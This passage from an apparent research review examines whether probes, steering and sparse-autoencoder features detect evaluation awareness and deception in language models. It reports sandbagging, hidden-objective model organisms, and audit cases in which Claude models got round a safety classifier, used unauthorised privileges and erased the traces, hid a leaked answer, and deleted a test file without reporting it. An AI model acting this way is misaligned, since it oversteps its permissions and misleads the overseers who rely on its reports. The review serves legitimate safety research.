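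Steering with the direction had little effect on sandbagging, recovering less than 5% of the accuracy that Llama lost when told to do badly. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was now deployed, not being evaluated, recovered 83%. The researchers suspect that Llama doesn't use this representation when it underperforms on purpose.

### Users' requests in a benchmark format

Devbunova (2026) tested the suspicion about formatting experimentally in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Researchers usually take test prompts from benchmarks with rigid layouts, such as four lettered options, and deployment prompts from conversational chat logs. Context and format always go together in such data, so a probe trained on it could score perfectly by recognising the layout.

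Devbunova's design crosses the two properties to give four groups of prompts:

| | Benchmark format | Conversational format |
|---|---|---|
| **From a test** | Questions from three benchmarks of knowledge, science and maths | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue |
| **From a user** | Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Users' requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations |

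The format transplant consists of users' requests rewritten by DeepSeek-V3, a language model. The model first sorted the requests by the kind of reasoning they needed and set aside those that didn't suit any of the benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, its instructions were to provide exactly four options, keep the original task, and avoid any mention of an evaluation.

Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using only the benchmark questions and the ordinary users' requests. The median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for users' requests, so she selected 1,076 requests that matched the questions in length. The table shows how often the probe classified each group as an evaluation. She also trained a second probe, discussed below, on all four groups.

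| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe classified nearly all of the rewritten requests as evaluations, with almost the same result at every layer Devbunova reports. When DeepSeek rewrote the requests in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe flagged almost none of them, so formal language was not the cause. Some early rewrites had accidentally included an answer, and removing these answers raised the share flagged from 55–70% to about 94%.

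This is strong evidence that the standard probe responds to a prompt's layout instead of its origin, but weaker evidence about awareness. A person who saw one of the rewritten requests, with its four lettered options, would probably also guess that it came from a test. If Llama made the same guess, a perfect probe for what Llama takes the prompt to be would flag the request too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probe detects only the lettered options or Llama's mistaken impression, based on those options, that the prompt came from a test. Devbunova claims only that this common way of training probes fails to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

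### Training on both formats

In the paired design, Devbunova trained a new probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the right answer. It misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests, down from 94.5%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as recovering "a genuine context signal".

That description is generous. Devbunova trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the other 20%, so the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Every deployment prompt, including the rewritten ones, began as a ShareGPT request. The probe could have learned to recognise the subjects that ShareGPT users ask about, or DeepSeek's way of writing a question. The problem is even clearer with the dialogues. An opening line such as a remark about the weather contains no sign that anybody is testing a model, yet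 the probe classified all of these lines as evaluations, probably because it had learned what lines from that dataset look like.

A fairer test would use evaluation prompts from a source not used in training. Devbunova ran a similar test on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. Both probes classified all 920 as deployment. These prompts are plain requests without an exam layout, so Llama itself may not have recognised them as tests. Still, the result gives no evidence that paired training produced a general detector of evaluations.

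### Thirty-five open models

In June 2026, Nayan and colleagues extended the evidence to 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They counted a model twice if it could run with or without written reasoning. They probed 35 of these with the method of the 2025 study. At the best layer, AUROC on SAD prompts ranged from 0.595 to 0.860. The best layer was, at the median, 46% of the way through the model, or about layer 15 of 32.

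They conclude that models encode the distinction well before they express it in their output. But the probes' AUROC, averaged across all layers, was close to 0.5 for most models and below 0.5 for several, so at some layers the probes tended to rank test prompts below users' prompts. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the probe's measured performance.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether prompts came from an evaluation. Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on chat transcripts. On Devbunova's four groups, its AUROC fell to 0.508, and the best model in the comparison reached only 0.622. Like the standard probe, the models apparently relied on format. Probes did better on the same prompts, with AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.752 for ten Gemma models, though these scores also come from the best layer.

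Nayan and colleagues trained a different probe on SAD prompts, then tested it on other SAD prompts with extra text attached, where it reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. One version opened every prompt with a statement that the assistant was being tested and that training might change its values. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at telling test prompts from users' prompts fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC barely changed. The researchers infer that the added text disrupted the model's answer but left its internal representation intact.

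Both results have a simpler explanation. Adding the same text to every prompt preserves the differences between the original prompts, so a probe that had learned to recognise their sources would still succeed. In nearly all of its new errors, the model classified a user's prompt as a test, which was reasonable because it had been told that it was being tested.

The researchers also looked for SAE features behind the probe direction in Gemma 3 1B, much as Anthropic has looked for evaluation-awareness features in released Claude models. No single feature came close to matching the direction, and the highest cosine similarity was 0.198. They described feature 547 as responding to the format of structured questions and answers, based on passages with its activations highlighted. But its average activation was only 1.6 on benchmark questions, compared with 44.6 on the opening lines of dialogues.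 The text-pattern explanation therefore fits the highlighted passages but not the average activations across the four groups.

Feature 15800 had an average activation of 12.3 on genuine benchmark questions and no more than 1.7 on any other group, including users' requests in the same format. It therefore responds to something other than layout. It might respond to the wording of those particular benchmarks, or it might activate because the questions were in the model's training data. Testing the feature on new questions written in the style of the benchmarks would help distinguish these explanations.

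### Why steering worked in one study and not another

Nayan and colleagues steered three models one layer at a time and found almost no effect, with AUROC changing by at most 0.017. Two months later, Heidari and colleagues also steered one layer at a time, but the four models they steered more often mentioned being tested. The judge's average rating rose by up to about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B.

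Nayan and colleagues measured how well a model ranked test transcripts above real conversations, while Heidari and colleagues measured how much suspicion the model expressed. Suppose a model's confidence that it is in a test is 0.6 for a test transcript and 0.4 for a real conversation, and steering adds 0.3 to both. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model now classifies both as tests, but the ranking and therefore the AUROC are unchanged. A direction that made a model suspect a test everywhere could thus have a large effect that would not appear in the AUROC, though it would raise the suspicion that Heidari and colleagues measured.

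Heidari and colleagues also steered much more strongly. They scaled their steering vector to the average length of an activation, so at full strength they added a vector about as long as the activation itself. Nayan and colleagues added up to 1.2 times a difference between average activations, which is typically far shorter. Finally, Heidari and colleagues used prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, which pressure the model to say something false and give it a reason to remark on being tested. Without steering, the ratings averaged less than 0.1, so they could rise a lot but barely fall, which may be why steering away from evaluation had little effect.

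Nayan and colleagues got a clear effect when they steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once. The share of transcripts that the model called evaluations rose from 78.7% to 85.2% for real evaluations and from 67.1% to 82.8% for ordinary conversations. AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.552, whereas it was 0.685 with a random vector. But when they reversed the sign, AUROC was 0.601 with the learned direction and 0.608 with the random vector, so much of that effect could come from disturbing the model.

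Heidari and colleagues compared their probes with random directions but did not report the same comparison for steering. This omission matters because steering with directions for other concepts can have similar effects. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, steering with sycophancy-related features increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features. Heidari and colleagues' steering results therefore don't show that their directions represent evaluation awareness in particular.

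### One question in two formats

Suppose a model receives this prompt:

> Question: A recipe for 12 biscuits uses 150 g of flour. How much flour is needed for 30 biscuits? (A) 300 g (B) 325 g (C) 375 g (D) 450 g. Answer:

A user might ask the same thing like this:

> hi, my biscuit recipe makes 12 and takes 150g flour. i need 30 for the school fair tomorrow, how much flour is that?

The answer to both is 375 g. The exam version contains several cues that a text pattern could include, and others that it would struggle with:

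| Cue | Can a text pattern express it? |
|---|---|
| "Question:" and "Answer:" | Yes, as exact strings |
| Four lettered options | Yes, for example as `@{:context multiple-choice question:}([:field option letter:][:field possible answer:])` |
| Impersonal wording and no reason for asking | Yes, but a reader has to judge whether it applies |
| The question comes from a benchmark that the model saw in training | Only as a list of the benchmark's questions |
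| Whoever wrote the prompt wants to find out what the model can do, and doesn't need any flour | No, because this is an inference about the writer's purpose |

A pattern based on the first two cues fails when a prompt's format doesn't reflect its purpose. If a parent pasted in the exam version while checking a child's homework, the pattern would match even though nobody was testing the model. It would also miss a real test if a researcher sent the message about the school fair to check the model's arithmetic.

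No internal feature could distinguish the researcher's message from the same message sent by a real baker, because both would produce the same activations. Lying is different because a model's weights can store its disbelief in a statement, whereas whether somebody is testing the model is a fact about the outside world. An evaluation-awareness feature can track only what the model takes the prompt to be, so researchers should judge it by how well it does that.

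As models get larger, they seem to use more than a prompt's format and artificial-looking details to recognise an evaluation. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain why. In models with under 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details such as made-up websites. In models with around 12 billion, about 60% did, and roughly 35% involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

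These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but another measurement is consistent with them. Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each token contributed to the classification. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. A short list of cues would therefore describe the smaller model better than the larger one.

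Format also matters for a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared the model's real conversations with simulated ones and with traditional evaluations, which can contain obvious cues such as exam-style questions. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates for simulated conversations were within 2.6 times those for real ones. Traditional evaluations had substantially higher rates.

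### Recognising the purpose of a test

The message about the school fair could also arouse suspicion without looking like an exam. If it continued, "the flour order goes on my boss's card and nobody checks it, so add whatever else you like," a model might infer that somebody had planted the temptation to see what it would do. One could describe the text as "an unsupervised opportunity to do wrong", but real users sometimes write such things too, so the suspicion depends on how plausible the whole situation is.

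*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November 2026, distinguishes recognizing exam questions from recognizing a tester's intent. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The table compares the original model's remarks with how often the trained model used the sign. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions.

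| | MMLU | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model remarks that this looks like a test question | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Original model remarks on an intention to evaluate it | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Trained model uses the sign | 99.7% | 5.0% |
| The same, when told that this is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| The same, when told that this is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% |

When it isn't told whether it is being evaluated, the trained model reacts to exam questions but mostly misses harmful requests, which the original model sometimes recognised as tests of its behaviour. A single statement in the system prompt denying that this is an evaluation nearly eliminates this reaction on the same MMLU questions, so it doesn't depend only on the format. "A multiple-choice question, unless the system prompt denies that this is an evaluation" describes part of this behaviour as a text pattern. Like the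 rule for Twitter addresses in GPT-2, this description includes an exception that top-activating examples would not reveal.

The researchers then tested whether ten probes, built from the original model, could predict the sign before the trained model wrote it. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Another, which used the same 16 pairs of prompts as Heidari and colleagues' probe, scored between 0.443 and 0.494 on three of the sets and 0.931 on the fourth. Every prompt in the fourth set began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Steering with the same direction at six layers still raised use of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. As Luikham found for deception, a direction can influence a behaviour without predicting it well.

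### The rest of situational awareness

The probe studies test only a narrow part of situational awareness, which is whether a model's activations differ between prompts from tests and prompts from users. They don't test whether the model knows which company made it, whether it is still in training, or whether its actions affect real people. Most of the prompts are also short, whereas an AI agent might work out that it is in a test only after many steps, for instance when it opens files that are inconsistent. The section-sign model provides little evidence about such cases, because on two sets of agent tasks it used the sign in at most 6.3% of its answers even when told it was being evaluated. This was probably because the tasks were so unlike its training data.

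Recognising a test is also different from acting on that recognition. Nayan and colleagues added various statements to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Compliance fell by 4.8 percentage points on average when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and by 5.8 points when it said that the situation was real. The second result would not be expected if models simply behaved better in tests. Across models, the quality of the internal probe was nearly unrelated to how well the model identified evaluations when asked (a rank correlation of −0.11).

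Even the contrast between testing and deployment is less clear than the design of the probes implies. Telling the section-sign model that it was deployed reduced its use of the sign on MMLU only from 99.7% to 98.3%, whereas telling it that this was not an evaluation reduced it to 0.1%. The researchers note that testing and deployment can overlap, as when a company evaluates a model already in use. Subtracting "deployment" from "evaluation" to build a direction treats them as opposites, so the direction may not match the distinction the model makes.

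## Safety features in audits of Claude models

Anthropic has looked for features with labels like "secrecy" and "strategic manipulation" in its own Claude models, sometimes while the models were doing realistic work. In some cases, nobody had told the model to deceive, so these cases are more relevant to real risks than a bluffing game. They are also much harder for anyone outside Anthropic to check.

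### The Claude 3 Sonnet features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest SAE had 34 million features, about 65% of which never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. To find features for a concept, the researchers often kept those that were active on all of several prompts about it and on none of some contrasting prompts. A Claude model wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of "AIs pretending to be good".

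The labels describe what the top-activating examples have in common. The researchers then tested some of them by steering, which here meant fixing a feature's strength at a multiple of its highest recorded value:

| Label | Some top-activating examples | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | "Black ops", anonymous donations, secret court orders | At 5 times the maximum, Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret |
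| Sycophantic praise | A toast to the Emperor Nero, "Your wisdom is unquestionable" | At 5 times the maximum, Claude lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented a common saying |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | People who are "torn" or in a "quandary" | At 2 times the maximum, Claude revealed a word it would otherwise have claimed to forget |

The last row comes from a small case study of deception. A user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude cannot do this, but it normally claimed that it had. The feature for internal conflicts was active just before this answer. When the researchers strengthened it, Claude repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. These results show that Claude could state the truth, but they don't establish that it represented its usual answer as false.

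The power-seeking features include one for "treacherous turns". Its examples include a company that fills its platform with advertisements once it dominates the market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after the defendant admits the charges. These passages share hardly any vocabulary, but "somebody cooperates until they have the upper hand, then betrays the other side" describes them both. A text-pattern explanation can therefore be quite abstract.

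However, all of these examples are about other people's behaviour. The SAEs' training text didn't include conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users, so the top-activating examples could not show whether a feature responds when Claude itself deceives someone. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They state that their work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety.

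Templeton and colleagues checked the labels of four features with straightforward interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the activating text matched each label, and the strongest activations matched very well. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its label, which an auditor would need to know to use a deception feature as an alarm. They also acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

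A feature's label can easily mislead. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude questions about itself, and the active features included some for destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. They warn against concluding that Claude is malicious or conscious. A feature for harmful AI might be active simply because Claude is explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

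Anthropic later used models' internal representations to check its safety tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, weakening its representation of being tested should make it behave worse. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* applied this idea to honeypots, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and to longer simulated conversations. In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the analysis for Claude Opus 4.6 and also used other interpretability methods.

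Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes experiments that replaced SAE features with three directions built from contrasting prompts. One direction contrasted agents that recognise they are being tested with agents that don't. The other two concerned monitoring and behaving differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each direction at every layer, at about the greatest strength that didn't make the output strange. The card reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour and describes them as in line with previous models.

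The controls were directions from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station." Suppressing the three test-related directions made the model mention less often that it was being tested and misbehave somewhat more. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

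The controls suggest that the increase wasn't merely due to disturbing the model, but they don't show that evaluation awareness was responsible. A direction built from prompts about monitoring could also represent caution in general, and a less cautious model would be more willing to help with misuse. Controls that use sentences about trains can't rule this out, because those sentences have nothing to do with caution. A better control would suppress a direction for caution about something other than tests.

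### Searching the training transcripts

Anthropic used SAE features more directly to monitor Mythos Preview's training. An automated pipeline generated contrasting pairs of texts for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the task's designers didn't intend). The pipeline used these pairs to select SAE features, and the researchers added others they had noticed in individual transcripts.

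They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. If that activation was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set, they flagged the transcript. A Claude-based system then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. After further filtering, people reviewed the most concerning groups.

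The discarding step assumes that the features respond to a subject as well as to the model's own conduct, so Claude has to read the transcript afterwards to separate the two. The threshold also guarantees many flags. If researchers monitored 50 independent features, each exceeding its threshold in 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts would be flagged by at least one feature (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Flags identify transcripts worth reading, and most of the evidence comes from reading them.

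Anthropic gives three examples of what the search found:

| Label of the active feature | What the model was doing |
|---|---|
| Strategic manipulation | Searching the file system for the criteria used to grade its task |
| Snooping and stealthy investigation; security bypass | Running system commands through an application finder after concluding that its own tools couldn't complete the task |
| Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | Emptying files because a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them |

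For each of these features, Anthropic shows top-activating examples and the tokens the feature most promotes. Together these support the labels better than the examples alone would, but neither comes from the situation in the transcript. The guilt label is the most doubtful. Anthropic worried that rewarding this episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally wrong. The feature might instead respond to any workaround for a missing tool. One could test this by having the user explicitly allow the model to empty the files. If the feature stayed just as active, "guilt" would be a poor label.

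### Features active during concealment

In a later episode, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate and left the flag out, but added a comment telling the user to supply the flag at launch. While it wrote the comment, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the comment mentioned none of these.

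The feature in this example may depend on surface cues, though it appears not to. The name of the original flag includes the words "dangerously" and "skip permissions", and the model had just written about the classifier's decision. Attention could have carried information from this earlier text to the later comment. Readings from another tool, which puts activations into words, suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the circumvention of a check but don't show that the model thought this was wrong.

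Anthropic also describes two rare cases in which early versions of the model covered up what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code into a configuration file. The code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and was designed to disable itself afterwards. Features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the clean-up commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active on the line that triggered the exploit. The model's stated reason for the clean-up, keeping later file comparisons tidy, is plausible. However, the text did contain cues, since the model had called its plan "sneaky".

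In the other case, the user had told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing a different problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that figure without disclosing that it had seen the answer. It also widened the confidence interval so the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

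In this second episode, no concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search, but features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The user's instruction was already in the conversation at both points, so the features weren't responding to the instruction alone. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active when the model adjusted the interval, but by then it was openly reasoning about how the interval would look. A reader of that reasoning could have given much the same description without access to the model's activations.

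The suspicion feature's label would be more convincing if the feature stayed inactive in a matched honest case, where the model saw the same leaked answer but told the user about it and widened the interval for an ordinary statistical reason. Anthropic found these two episodes by investigating transcripts and did not construct matched pairs, so this comparison is not available.

### When steering reverses a label

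Anthropic also tested how the feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" affected the model's behaviour. In one coding session, the model needed credentials to sign its work but didn't have them. It searched the file system and tried to extract them from a running program's memory. The feature was active from time to time, most strongly when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

Strengthening the feature and suppressing it both made the search less likely. When the feature was suppressed, the model tried to finish the task by ordinary means, and when it was strengthened, the model more often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other cases, moderate strengthening increased bad behaviour, and further strengthening led to refusals.

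Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both a dangerous action and disapproval of it. On this reading, a little steering evokes the action, while a lot also evokes the disapproval. This fits the results, and it means that a label naming only the action omits the disapproval, which is an important part of the feature. An auditor also could not treat a high activation as a sign that the model is about to misbehave, since the model might be about to refuse.

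Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. A label that correctly described a feature's effects in one version of the model might therefore be wrong for the next, even if the same text still activated the feature.

### Emotions or situations

Anthropic also studied emotion vectors, which it built by comparing activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced the model's deliberation and made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards "frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect. In separate tests, the activation of a desperation vector rose as the model repeatedly failed at a task, then fell when it found a way to cheat.

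In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that these results don't establish that emotions drive the behaviour. The behaviour might instead come from the model's representation of its situation, including how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Because people often describe such situations in emotional language, vectors built from emotional stories would partly align with that representation. They would capture only its projection onto the space they span and miss any part perpendicular to all of them.

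On this view, finding a way to cheat lowers desperation because the model is no longer stuck. Peiris points to an episode in which vectors for hope and satisfaction became active when the model presented an incorrect proof. Although the proof was wrong, the situation resembled that of somebody presenting finished work. The episode is weaker evidence against the emotional account than Peiris suggests, because a person who wrongly believes a proof is correct may also feel satisfied.

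Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during the two cover-ups, for which Anthropic published SAE features but no emotion readings. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, emotion-based monitoring would miss an important kind of misbehaviour. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for reward hacking become active before desperation rises, which would make desperation less likely to be the cause.

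A simpler test would compare the directions of the features and the emotion vectors. The emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Each alone therefore accounts for about 1.7% (0.13²) of the feature's squared length, though many emotion vectors together could account for more. Peiris wants the same figures for the concealment features.

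Flat emotion readings would be informative, but active ones would not settle whether the emotional account is right. Peiris writes that this account would hold if the two kinds of reading rose and fell together, but a projection of the situation would also rise whenever the situation had emotional overtones. The same doubt applies to SAE labels. "Strategic manipulation" is a human phrase for what some top-activating examples have in common, but the feature could track part of a situation, such as working around an obstacle that somebody else controls.

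### A concept the SAEs missed

In another case from the Mythos Preview audit, the user told the model to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. The model's changes broke a different test, and it deleted that test's file without mentioning the deletion in its final report. Readings from the tool that puts activations into words repeatedly mentioned a grader, although the model never wrote about one. An SAE feature for self-aware rule breaking was active, but the researchers did not find the feature they expected for awareness of a grader. They suspected that the SAE might be too small to have learned one.

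Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a more systematic attempt to measure grader awareness with SAEs, which again failed. The researchers suggest that either the feature didn't exist or their way of interpreting features was inadequate. They link both possibilities to grader awareness being "a complex, compositional concept", meaning one made up of simpler parts. The model has to represent that somebody will assess its work, what they will look for, and perhaps how to satisfy them without doing the task properly.

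Simple directions, which the researchers made by subtracting one activation from another, did better. They took the activation at the end of a sentence that mentioned a training episode and grading, and subtracted the activation at the end of a shorter one, "The Assistant is writing code:". In coding tasks that invited the model to exploit the grader, these directions were more active on transcripts where another method had already found grader awareness. Suppressing similar directions lowered the model's reward and made it less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions.

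A simple direction could therefore partly capture information that the researchers had found no SAE feature for. The direction may not represent grader awareness exactly, because the sentences used to build it also differed in length and wording.

By June, Anthropic had switched from SAE features to trained probes for its main search of training transcripts, and it ran the probes on every transcript for most of the later training. One probe, for "feeling bored", unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model copied a reference solution and presented the work as its own. The probe was useful there, but reviewers could not have predicted the finding from its label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relies on natural language autoencoders, which put activations directly into words, to examine the model's internals.

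### Selected cases and private features

The system cards contain some of the most realistic evidence available, because the models were highly capable, the tasks were often long, and some of the misbehaviour was spontaneous. But Anthropic selected the episodes, and for Mythos Preview it often examined a transcript because feature activations were high. One would therefore expect the published examples to show the feature active during bad behaviour, even if it was active much more often during harmless behaviour.

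It would help to know what share of flagged transcripts involved the labelled behaviour, and what share of all such behaviour the features flagged. The first requires only a careful count of the false alarms. The second is much harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the times the model concealed something. The September audit of Mythos 5.1 can't provide this number, because it started from transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

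The SAEs and most of the transcripts are also private, so outside researchers can't insert words into a passage to see whether the "strategic manipulation" feature responds, or search for counterexamples as Ma and colleagues did for reasoning features. They can only read the examples that Anthropic chose to publish. Within the company, Claude models did much of the sorting and judging. In discussing a related audit, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions. Several Claude-based checks therefore provide less independent confirmation than the same number of checks by unrelated evaluators would, though this doesn't mean the verdicts are wrong.

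### A hidden objective known in advance

A model organism avoids one of these problems because the researchers know what the auditors should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training as a substitute for human judgement. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had only been taught about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

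Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Their methods included SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not have access to the model's weights or training data.

SAE features helped auditors connect a strange answer to its likely cause. An auditor could see which features were active during the answer, then read the passages that activated them most strongly. If those passages described what reward models supposedly prefer, the auditor had a good explanation for the unwanted chocolate in the answer. The method succeeded in this case because a text-pattern explanation of a feature led to a hidden objective.

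Later work with this organism found that the SAE revealed the model's objective only when the SAE's own training data described that objective. The SAE therefore worked much like a search tool, leading auditors from the model's behaviour to documents that already contained the answer. This can still help a developer who has billions of documents and doesn't know which ones to read. But an objective that emerged from rewards alone might not be described in any document, and the feature's top-activating examples would then not reveal the objective as clearly.

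Anthropic suggests looking for grader awareness by choosing more targeted data for training the SAE or interpreting its features. This could help auditors look for a concept, but it has a similar drawback because they would have to think of the concept first.

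## Reading activations out in plain language

Two newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly, without feature labels. An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, such as whether the model is keeping a secret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. Because both produce whole sentences, they could in principle report a belief or intention that isn't tied to any particular wording. Whether they do depends on where the content of those sentences comes from.

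### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (December 2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. They run the original model on some text and record its activations. The oracle then receives a prompt with one placeholder token for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

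h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the activation it is added to, so the same oracle can read vectors from different layers. The oracle can also read the difference between two activations.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- **System prompts:** the model has an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's tone or constraints.
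- **Classification:** the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, for instance whether a statement is true.
- **Context prediction:** the oracle sees activations from up to 20 neighbouring tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. About 60% of the examples are of this kind.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on secrets that never appear in the text. Their best-known example uses 20 model organisms that play a version of the game Taboo. Each gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it, and the word is also absent from the prompt and the organism's training data. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

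In another test, they taught models facts about 100 fictional people and then gave them only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva". When asked for the person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The correct answers must come from the models' weights, since the sentence contains only a name. But the oracles state wrong answers as readily as right ones because they were never trained to express doubt.

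### Rebuilding the text from the activation

An oracle can also give a correct answer without reading anything about the model's state, by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text, as any language model could. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an activation almost always identifies its text, so this reconstruction is possible in principle, and context prediction trains the oracle extensively to do it.

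Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this could explain some earlier successes. They tested two older methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64% accuracy, the same as an ordinary Llama given only the text. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama given the reconstructed text did about as well on most of the tasks. When the model under study and the model describing it had different factual knowledge, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge.

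A stricter test keeps the text the same and varies the model's internal state. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one with a key fact missing. For example, one version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gives only its floor area. They inserted the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning on both versions, and asked the oracle about the activations on those words. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. The test is valid only if the activations on those words encoded the missing fact, which the researchers could have checked with a probe.

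In a similar experiment, Jakkli and colleagues changed the reasoning that led a model to backtrack but left the words they examined unchanged. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, each time by repeating a keyword from just before those words.

Oracles were much better at detecting a weak steering vector. When the researchers steered a model slightly towards pirates, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the output. This may help explain the Taboo results, because fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour can act like adding a constant vector to its activations. An oracle that finds such a vector might miss a goal that a model acquired in ordinary training.

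Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems with four changes to the training:

- They replaced the system-prompt questions with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, chosen so that the earlier text alone was unlikely to give the answer.
- For context prediction, they used text that the model itself had written.
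- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers.
- They doubled the strength of the added vector.

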